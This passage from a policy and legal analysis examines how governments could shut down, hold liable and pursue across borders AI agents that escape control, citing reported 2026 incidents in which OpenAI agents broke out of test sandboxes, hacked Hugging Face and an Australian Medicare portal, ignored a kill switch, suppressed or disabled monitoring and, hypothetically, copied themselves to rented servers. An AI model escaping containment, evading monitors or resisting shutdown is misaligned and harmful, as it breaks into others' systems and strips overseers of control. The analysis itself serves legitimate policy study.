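The bill Anthropic backs offers more protection, since a judge decides first. That works well for a release, because a model nobody can use yet will rarely do much harm while the court considers the evidence, but less well for a system already attacking somebody. In July, OpenAI's agents needed only hours to spread across Hugging Face's clusters.

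California's plan to act first and have a court review the order afterward seems the best of the three for a running system, especially if the final law requires a hearing within days. Legislators could still require a judge's approval before the state blocks a release. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

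### Harm to people who depend on a model

Shutting down a model can break the products customers have built on it without warning. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. The measure was meant to prevent hacking, but the companies defending critical infrastructure against it also lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses under the AI Kill Switch Act.

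Graduated measures are the main safeguard. If a model has learned to bypass its monitoring while running code, a company could disable code execution and leave the chatbot available. Homeland Security would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its rules. Moving customers to an earlier version would often help, as it helped in June that Anthropic's older models were available. But the earlier version may have the same weakness, and software built around one model may work badly with another.

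### Will the switch work?

Shutdown can also fail technically. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch", got past several fail-safes and kept running until somebody stopped it manually. When OpenAI shut down its research model in July, it missed one version at first.

A developer can deal with a model that resists commands by keeping the controls outside the model's reach, for instance by being able to cut the power or network connection of the machines it runs on. To avoid missing a version, the developer needs an accurate record of everywhere the model runs.

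California's proposal is better on this point because developers would have to demonstrate before an emergency that they could shut their models down. The AI Kill Switch Act would expressly require inspections only after an order. Its binding rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law, while the department would have 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies might therefore have to build the capability before they knew what the government considered good practice.

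### Orders with no addressee

A developer with a perfectly reliable shutdown switch may still be unable to stop copies of a model that it does not run. The table shows how the EU power and the three American proposals would apply to the two hypothetical cases.

| | Model that copies itself to rented servers | Altered open-weight model with no operator |
|---|---|---|
| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | Commission can restrict the original in the EU, but the provider cannot recall the copies | Commission can ask the original developer to stop supplying the published version |
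| AI Kill Switch Act | Order stops the original only | Model too cheap to train for the bill to cover it |
| Bill Anthropic backs | Judge can stop a further release of the original | No release left to stop |
| California's report | Order stops the original only | Nobody known who could carry out an order |

Suppose the AI Kill Switch Act is in force and a frontier model copies itself to rented servers in three countries. The model has gained unauthorised access to its own weights, so Homeland Security can issue an order unless the exclusion for testing applies. The developer turns off the original that evening and confirms this. Inspectors agree that the original is off, and the company owes no penalty even though all three copies are still running.

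The hosting companies could close the accounts, but the secretary could not order them to under this bill, because they only rent out machines and neither offer the model to customers nor earn $500 million from it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency power as letting Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development, which would leave a similar gap. Stopping the original might still be sensible, since it could escape again, but its customers would lose their service and the copies would be unaffected.

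An earlier order could prevent this. If, outside a test, the model had first hidden its actions from the developer's monitoring, that alone would be a covered incident, and officials could have the model suspended while it still ran only on the developer's machines. California's proposal would let officials act on a serious risk of loss of control, before any incident. Either order would depend on someone noticing the warning signs and telling the government in time.

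As written, the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the altered open-weight model. On the assumptions used above, a model with 70 billion parameters, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would need about 3.5 million GPU-hours. That would cost $9 million to $14 million, roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold. Homeland Security could lower the threshold, and when it updates the definitions it would have to consider how companies make their weights available. The original developer might then come under the law, but it could only remove the files from its own download page.

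Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is closer to the problem. WLRN reports that its sponsors want federal guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Such guidelines might help a company notice an unfamiliar agent on its network. They would help less with a neglected server whose owner does not check it, and verifying the builder would not help if the builder had only published the original weights. The copies would stop when the owners of the infected machines removed them or a network operator cut those machines off. Neither the EU power nor the three American proposals would let officials order the owners or operators to act.

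## Who is liable when no human ordered the act

A shutdown order can only prevent further harm, so liability law has to settle whether somebody must pay for harm already done or has committed a crime. Hacking cases usually depend on what a person meant to do. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so California has turned to older, more general laws.

### Why hacking law is hard to apply

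The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its most familiar offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. Its damage offences require either intentional access or knowingly transmitting code intended to cause damage, so even serious carelessness is not enough.

An AI agent cannot commit these offences because the CFAA applies only to people, companies and other legal entities. If somebody tells an agent to break into a bank's computers, that person commits the offence, using the agent as a tool. But OpenAI's staff told their agents to solve test problems inside a sandbox. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone at the company meant the agents to enter other people's computers.

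Robert Morris was convicted under the CFAA, in an early case, for releasing the 1988 Morris worm. He argued that he had not meant to crash thousands of machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law then required intent only for the unauthorised access, and he had written the worm to get into machines he had no right to use. OpenAI, by contrast, had set up its test to keep the agents in.

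A company can commit a crime through its employees, so its liability can depend on what they knew. If staff saw that agents were breaking into outside servers and let the run continue because the results were useful, prosecutors could argue that the staff intended the next break-in. Evidence that staff missed or misjudged an alarm would not show that intent.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they must prove a violation of the same provisions, and the statute bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. British law has a similar gap, since the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised.

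### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

Civil liability often requires only carelessness. In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, under AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

AB 316 alone does not make anyone liable. The plaintiff must still prove every element of a claim, and the defendant may still show that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that others share the blame. For example, OpenAI could not defeat a claim by showing that the agents themselves chose Hugging Face as a target, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to. The two arguments rely on much the same facts, so judges may find them hard to distinguish.

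A plaintiff could try several kinds of claim:

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Who can bring it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and this caused damage the law compensates | Victims |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is uncommon, carries a high risk that reasonable care cannot remove, and caused the harm | Victims |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that many people share | Public authorities, and people who suffered a special injury |
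| Unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property |

### Negligence and dangerous activities

The strongest part of a negligence case against OpenAI would be its conduct before the attack. Agents had reached the internet in May, and on-call staff let a run continue after a security alert in June. American judges sometimes decide whether leaving out a precaution was careless by comparing its cost (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The omission is negligent if:

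B < P × L

Suppose that disconnecting a hacking test from the internet costs $2 million in delays. Without this precaution, there is a 5% chance that agents break into another company and cause a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so the developer should have paid for the precaution. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real probability well. But a developer whose agents have already escaped several times can hardly treat the risk as negligible.

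Evidence that a developer's precautions were normal for the industry is relevant but not a complete defence, because an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their boats had no working radio to receive the forecast, even though few tugboats carried one.

The weakest part of a negligence claim would be the damage. Negligence law mainly covers injuries to people and damage to physical property. Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly staff time and the cost of investigating and securing its systems. A California court could classify these as purely economic losses, which defendants usually don't have to pay for unless they had a special relationship with the victim.

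Under strict liability, plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness. The standard example is companies that blast rock with explosives, which must pay for the damage even if they took every reasonable precaution. In deciding whether strict liability applies, courts consider, among other things, whether care could have removed the risk. For plaintiffs in the Hugging Face case, evidence that a better sandbox would have kept the agents in therefore supports a negligence claim but undermines a strict liability claim. Strict liability would fit better if agents kept escaping from the best sandboxes anyone could build, and if they caused physical harm.

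The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, imposes a different kind of strict liability. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by defective products, including software, and claimants do not have to prove fault. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but only individuals can claim. Hugging Face could not have used it because it is a company and because the directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

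### Nuisance and unfair competition

Public nuisance began as a remedy for problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. In California, a nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people. Courts weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct and can order the defendant to remove the hazard or pay for its removal.

States have tried to extend nuisance law to dangerous products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it refused to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. AI testing differs from both cases because the harm comes from the company's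 own operations, which makes it somewhat more like a factory that lets fumes escape.

California's Unfair Competition Law is broader still. It covers business practices that are unlawful because they break another law, unfair because of the harm they do, or fraudulent because they are likely to deceive the public. When the attorney general sues over a misleading statement, the state need not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statement. The state can therefore sue over an AI company's safety promises without showing that anyone intended a hack.

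### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta used these last two laws when he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the agents' cyberattacks. No court appears to have ruled on either claim by early December, so both remain allegations.

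California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI allegedly built protections into its public products but deliberately left them out during experiments, while assuring the public that the experiments were strictly controlled. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it violated its own internal policies.

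The complaint refers to OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. That simplifies OpenAI's published account, in which its staff made the connection while following up a separate alert. In both versions, the company was late to understand what its agents had done.

The state also alleges a wider pattern, citing incidents involving software repositories, websites and government databases, including non-public data from Australian government sites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta also noted that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

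California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest 80 attacks of the same kind. The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, so the total may include agents that broke out briefly and harmed nobody.

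California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach and served a subpoena about a month later, according to his office. The state now accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

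The state wants injunctions, civil penalties, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and any profits the court traces to the alleged misconduct. NPR refers to "monetary damages", which would compensate victims for their losses, but the complaint's title lists equitable relief and civil penalties, which go to the government.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the breach the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

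Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they should not have. That may help OpenAI show that its testing was reasonable by industry standards, but it would help little against the claim of deception. If OpenAI told the public that its tests were under constant oversight when they were not, that statement would be false regardless of incidents at other companies.

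### Why the state did not rely on SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state could allege a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice in its unfair competition claim, but press accounts of the complaint mention no such allegation.

The state would have had trouble arguing that OpenAI violated SB 53 by not reporting the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report it. Lawyers can argue that the agents' deception of OpenAI met the threshold, but the attorney general would have had to contradict the state's own official.

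He could instead have accused OpenAI of not following its published safety framework, since he alleges that it broke internal policies. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the $2,500 maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state would have to identify a promise in the framework that OpenAI broke, and might have to prove that the prototype exceeded the law's size threshold. SB 53's penalty section also does not provide for an injunction, which may be what the state wants most.

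The choice shows that a state can sue over escaped agents without a law written for them. It also shows how little SB 53 helped in the best-known such case, less than a year after the law took effect. The older laws have a weakness too, because a deception claim depends on what the company told the public. A developer that had promised less about its tests would be harder to sue for deception, though the state could still claim that the tests were a nuisance.

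### What OpenAI might have to pay

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If each reported loss of control counts as one violation, the sum is small:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

The total for both named defendants would be $400,000. But the Unfair Competition Law does not define what counts as a single violation, so a court could count violations differently.

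| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| An action in Hugging Face's technical timeline | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
| A person who received a misleading safety statement | 1 million (assumed) | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

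Courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In a 1973 case about encyclopaedia salesmen, California's supreme court counted the people to whom the salesmen had made false statements. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Counting people would suit Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public. He would still have to show which statements were misleading and roughly how many people they reached, and the judge could set the penalty far below the maximum based on how serious the conduct was.

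Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine depends more on the size of the company than on the number of violations. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the 3% maximum is €300 million, about 1,500 times the $200,000 figure if one ignores the exchange rate. A company of that size takes in $200,000 roughly every ten minutes. The EU could impose the fine only if the Act covers the test, and lawyers disagree about whether it does.

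The injunction could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. A detailed order might specify how OpenAI must isolate a hacking test, when it must stop one and which outside expert may inspect its logs. Intentionally breaching the injunction would carry a further penalty of up to $6,000 a day, which is trivial for OpenAI, but a judge could also hold the company in contempt of court.

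An injunction would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors could keep testing as before, so the complaint about being singled out has some merit. A judge is also less able than a regulator to update technical rules every few months. But the court could act before legislators agree on a general standard, and a settlement with OpenAI might give them a draft to work from.

### Other investigations

Reuters reports that several other attorneys general have said they are investigating breaches linked to OpenAI's models. Other states have already sued over different issues. Eight states sued in October over claims that ChatGPT encouraged users to harm themselves or others. The Florida Attorney General had earlier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over dangers to ChatGPT users, including children.

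An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so it would usually seek an order first and penalties only if the company broke that order.

### Escaped copies, thieves and people who alter a model

Suppose, in the first hypothetical case, one of the copies on rented servers steals money from a business to pay for the servers. The business could sue the original developer for failing to secure the weights, and under AB 316 the developer could not defend itself by blaming the copy. The developer could still claim that nobody could have foreseen the escape, but each published replication experiment weakens that argument.

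The developer's liability would not last forever, because courts limit it to harm reasonably connected with the risk that made the conduct careless. A theft in the week after the escape is closely connected with the developer's poor security. The connection is much weaker if a copy retrains itself for two years and then causes harm from a server whose owner ignored repeated warnings. That owner might have to bear part of the loss.

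A public nuisance claim might be more useful. Although the developer cannot switch off the copies, a court could order it to pay others to find and remove them, much as California courts ordered paint companies to pay for dealing with lead in homes.

If a person steals a model's weights, the thief is liable for what follows, but may be abroad or unknown. Courts are usually reluctant to make the victim of a theft pay for the thief's later acts. In California, someone who leaves the keys in a car is generally not liable if a thief runs somebody over. But in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), the state's supreme court held that contractors could be liable for leaving bulldozers unlocked. Some young men had started one, couldn't stop it and abandoned it, and it injured people. A court might treat a model that can break into computers more like the bulldozer than the car, especially if its developer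 knew that others wanted to steal it and protected it badly.

A claim is hardest to bring in the second hypothetical case, in which someone alters an open-weight model and it spreads with no known operator. AB 316 also applies to people who modify AI, but that does not help victims if nobody can find the person. The original developer released the weights lawfully, and someone else deliberately made them dangerous. Even if the victims showed that the release was careless, the developer could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another company's open-weight model and caused the same harm. This argument would often succeed because so many such models exist. It would be much weaker if the released model was clearly more capable of spreading than any other.

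### Registering agents or making them legal persons

One proposal is to register agents. Each agent would carry an identifier linked to a person or company responsible for it, and websites or hosting companies could turn away agents without one. Registration would have helped Hugging Face trace the attack to OpenAI if the agents had kept their identifiers. But a model that rents servers under false customer details might also use a stolen identifier, and nobody would register a program they had altered to spread illegally.

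A more radical idea is to let victims sue the AI system itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and in 2020 Parliament decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws banning legal personality for AI.

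Supporters of legal personality for AI agents point out that companies are legal persons despite having no minds, and that victims would always have somebody to sue. But a judgment against an agent with no money is worthless, and developers could use the agent to shield themselves from claims. Legislators could require every agent to have assets or insurance. Victims' protection would then come from the insurance, which the law can require developers to buy without making the agent a person.

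Neither insurance nor legal personality would help much with the altered open-weight model, because nobody would have insured it. Many countries compensate the victims of hit-and-run drivers from a fund that motor insurers pay into. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, which would compensate victims without anyone having to find the person who altered the model.

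## Enforcement when copies run in several countries

A fine or judgment against a developer does not stop an escaped copy. To do that, someone has to act on the machine it runs on, which may be in a country where neither the regulator nor the court has authority.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers: making rules, judging in court whether someone broke them, and enforcing them, for example by seizing a server. States often apply their rules to conduct abroad and try foreigners for breaking them. But a state's officials normally cannot act on another state's territory without its consent, a principle that an international court set out in the *Lotus* case of 1927.

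The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission can therefore fine a developer in San Francisco, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. But Commission officials cannot enter a data centre in Nevada, and American courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties. The EU's leverage comes mainly from what the company has in Europe, such as subsidiaries, bank accounts and paying customers. An escaped copy has no such assets, so the EU could act against it directly only through the server it runs on, if that server is in Europe.

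### How police took down Emotet

The closest tested precedent is the takedown of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. Police took it down in January 2021:

1. Germany's federal police began investigating in 2018 and followed the trail from one control server to the next. The operators had several hundred servers around the world, and Dutch police found two of the three main ones in the Netherlands.
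2. Eight countries (the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Ukraine) prepared to act together, each under its own law. The EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinated them.
3. In the last week of January, police took over the control servers, and Ukrainian officers searched the homes of suspected operators.
4. Infected computers regularly asked the control servers for updates, so police replaced the update with a file of their own. It cut each computer off from the criminals and uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. It did not remove other malicious software that Emotet had let in.

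The US Justice Department counted about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide in the ten months before the takedown, more than 45,000 of them in the United States.

Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown. Its operators rebuilt it using another botnet, TrickBot, which installed Emotet on computers it already controlled.

### Qakbot and Rule 41

An American search warrant traditionally covered only the issuing judge's own district, which made it awkward to clean computers across the country. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge approve remote searches across districts in two situations. The first is when somebody has used technology to hide the machine's location. The second is when the investigation concerns a damage offence under the CFAA, the main American hacking law, and the damaged computers are in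 five or more districts.

In August 2023 the FBI used a warrant from a federal court in Los Angeles against Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. After gaining access to the operators' servers, agents redirected the botnet's traffic through FBI servers, which instructed the infected computers to download an uninstaller. The warrant covered only Qakbot, so agents could not read the computer owners' files or remove other malware. Six European countries took part, and the Justice Department seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

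Rule 41 gives American judges no authority over computers abroad, yet the uninstaller also went to foreign machines. No government seems to have objected publicly. The removal helped the owners, and the infected computers had initiated contact with the control servers, so the FBI did not have to break into each computer. French authorities were more careful when they dealt with another malicious program, PlugX, in 2024. They let other countries decide whether to have the machines on their territory cleaned.

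By December 2023 Microsoft had found Qakbot in new phishing emails. In May 2025 American prosecutors charged a man in Moscow with leading the group behind it and alleged that he kept attacking companies by other methods after the takedown. Russia does not extradite its citizens.

### Where the comparison fails

The takedowns show that police in many countries can act on the same day against machines whose operators used false names. They also show that this takes a lot of preparation, and that a network can recover if someone who can rebuild it stays free. If an AI system replicates, any surviving copy might be able to rebuild the network.

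Police would have far fewer places to search for a large model than for Emotet, because Emotet could run on an ordinary office computer and a large model needs several data-centre GPUs. Most of those places belong to companies that keep billing records. This advantage shrinks as smaller models become more capable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns, citing an Anthropic report from October 2026, that models may soon be able to replicate without access to a data centre.

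The greatest difference is that police reached every Emotet and Qakbot victim through the control servers. Independent copies of a model would have no central server and no update channel, so police would have to find each copy separately. Suppose they have a 90% chance of finding any given copy, and that finding one does not help them find another. The probability of finding all *n* copies is then:

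0.9ⁿ

If authorities had a 90% chance of stopping each copy, independent of the others, their chance of stopping every copy would be about 73% for three copies and about 12% for 20. The 90% is invented, and in practice one copy would often provide clues to others. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for habits that agents share, such as a preference for certain domain names or cloud providers. But an agent might notice that other copies had stopped answering and change those habits itself, whereas a botnet adapts only when its operators do.

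American police might also lack the legal basis they used against Qakbot. The five-district provision applies only to investigations of CFAA damage offences, which require a person to act with intent, and a rented server is not a damaged computer. Investigators could try the provision on hidden locations, or get an ordinary warrant for a server whose location they knew. All three options require a suspected crime. At first, police could reasonably suspect that a human thief had copied the weights, and a judge would probably agree. Their case would weaken if the developer's logs showed that the model had acted alone.

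### What the cybercrime treaties cover

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime has been in force since 2004 and has about 80 parties, including the United States, Japan, Australia and nearly all EU countries. China and Russia have not joined. Members must make hacking a crime, have an office that answers requests around the clock, and be able to order companies to preserve data before anyone deletes it. Police may access data stored in another member state without asking its government only if the data is public or someone with the right to disclose it consents.

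The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. China, Russia and the EU signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification and apparently had fewer than 40 by early December 2026. It could eventually connect countries that the Budapest Convention does not. Human rights groups oppose it because governments could use its broad evidence-sharing rules against journalists and dissidents.

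Both treaties mainly help police get evidence. The Budapest Convention also requires members to let their own police block access to data during a computer search, and another member can ask for help with such a search. But neither treaty obliges a state to shut down a dangerous server just because another state asks. Both apply to criminal investigations and define hacking as an intentional act by a person. If no human intended the escape, a government could refuse to help by arguing that there was no crime.

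### The rented servers, country by country

Suppose an American developer's model copies itself to rented servers, and the copies run in Germany, the United States and a third country whose government will not cooperate.

| Step | Who can act | Basis in Germany and the United States | In the third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the copy | Developer and hosting company | Mostly voluntary | Voluntary |
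| Preserve evidence | Hosting company, at police request | National law, with the Budapest Convention for requests between the two | Only if the company or government agrees |
| Switch off the server | Hosting company or police | Rental contract, or a warrant or police order | Only the company or local authorities |
| Stop the payments | Payment company or cryptocurrency exchange | Contract and money-laundering law | Payment companies based elsewhere can still act |
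| Block the traffic | Network operators | Contract or court order | Operators elsewhere can refuse the server's traffic |

#### Finding the copies

The developer would probably have the best first clue, because its network logs may show where the weights went. Those logs could lead investigators to one server, but not necessarily to copies made from it. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting replication across infrastructure as low from outside, but high if regulators have access to the companies' data. Cloud providers hold much of that data, and most are not looking for escaped models.

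Few rules require cloud companies to look for AI copies running on their servers. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what customers store. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires cloud providers to report serious incidents affecting their own services, but renting a server and paying for it on time does not cause such an incident. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. It apparently never finalized the rule, which would not have covered a copy that posed as an American customer.

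Once police have an address, they can get the customer's details fairly quickly. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's electronic evidence rules have let a court or prosecutor in one member state order data directly from a hosting company that serves customers in another. The company normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure. The customer's details would be false in this case, but the payment records and login addresses might be real enough to lead to other servers.

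#### Switching off the German and American copies

The hosting companies could act fastest. Giving false details almost certainly breaches their rental terms, so they could suspend the account without waiting for a judge. They should first save a snapshot of the machine, since its files may show where other copies run. Police would need to coordinate the timing, as they did with Emotet. If the German company acted on Monday and the American one on Wednesday, the remaining copies would have two days to rent replacements.

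If a hosting company refused, German police could use their power to prevent danger, which does not depend on a crime. They can order the owner of a dangerous object to make it safe, even if the owner did nothing wrong. A server running an uncontrolled model could count as such an object. This power fits the case better than hacking law because police do not have to prove intent. American federal police have no equally broad power, so they would need an injunction or a warrant based on a suspected crime.

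The developer could also go to court itself. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained an American court order against servers used by TrickBot, partly by claiming that the criminals behind it had infringed Microsoft's copyright. Companies in such cases sue unnamed defendants and ask for an order that binds the hosting companies. A developer whose weights had left its servers might rely on copyright or trade secret law, though a court would have to decide whether it could grant an order when there might be no human defendant.

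Payment companies in both countries must verify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Bollinger and colleagues see unusual billing and purchases of computing power as useful signs for investigators. Freezing an account would not stop a server whose rent was paid in advance, but it would make it harder for the copy to rent another. Cryptocurrency in a wallet that the copy controls is harder to freeze, unless its issuer can block individual wallets.

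#### The copy in the third country

The American or German government can ask the third country for legal assistance, but this is slow even between cooperative states. A 2013 UN study found a median response time of about 150 days. In Air and colleagues' experiments, a model copied itself to another machine in less than an hour.

Persuading the hosting company would often be quicker, since it may want to keep its foreign customers and bank accounts even if its government is hostile. If it refuses, network operators elsewhere can stop carrying its traffic, and governments can impose sanctions. In February 2025, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company that they accused of supplying a ransomware gang. Sanctions cut a company off from much of the financial system, but its machines can keep running. Blocking the company's traffic would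 not help either if the copy could reach the internet through another network.

The remaining option is to disable the server remotely without permission. States disagree on whether this is lawful. The British government said in 2018 that it saw no specific rule in international law against such an intrusion, beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. France considers that a cyber intrusion can violate its sovereignty. A government could also plead necessity, which excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger. That argument would be plausible if the copy was about to disrupt hospitals, but weak if it was only renting servers.

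The takedown is incomplete while the third copy runs, because that copy could rent new servers in Germany the same week. Stopping it would then depend more on whether hosting companies verify their customers than on how quickly police closed the first two accounts.

The altered open-weight model with no operator is closer to a botnet because it runs on hijacked machines. An American judge might use the five-district provision if investigators suspected someone had released it deliberately. But police would have no control server to seize, so they would have to warn the owners or access the machines one at a time, and only in countries that agreed.

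### The Medicare portal: 83 days before notice

All these steps depend on somebody noticing the copy and telling the right people. A breach of an Australian government website by an OpenAI agent in June 2026 shows how long that can take, even when the developer controls the agent and the two governments are allies. The agent did not copy itself. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it had none of a public model's usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The dates come mainly from documents tabled in parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

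| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 88 |
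| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute were told | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It then waited at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and did so by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact technical staff instead of ministers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he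 concluded it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

The Australian side also lost time, though much less. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and rated the incident as low impact, and news of it reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Nothing suggests the delay increased the harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying nobody believed personal information had been accessed at that stage.

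Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have found the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It had also become faster at reporting incidents, informing the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. If a copy were running on servers its developer did not control, the developer would have no logs of the copy's actions and might have nothing to report.

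A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the delay. If the law had set a 72-hour deadline like New York's and a definition wide enough to cover this breach, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The 54 days before that depended on how well OpenAI monitored its own agents.

### What Australia has decided so far

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans independent checks of models, a duty to report incidents rapidly, and a new AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. None of this was law by early December, and the government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that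 Australia will make reporting mandatory, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

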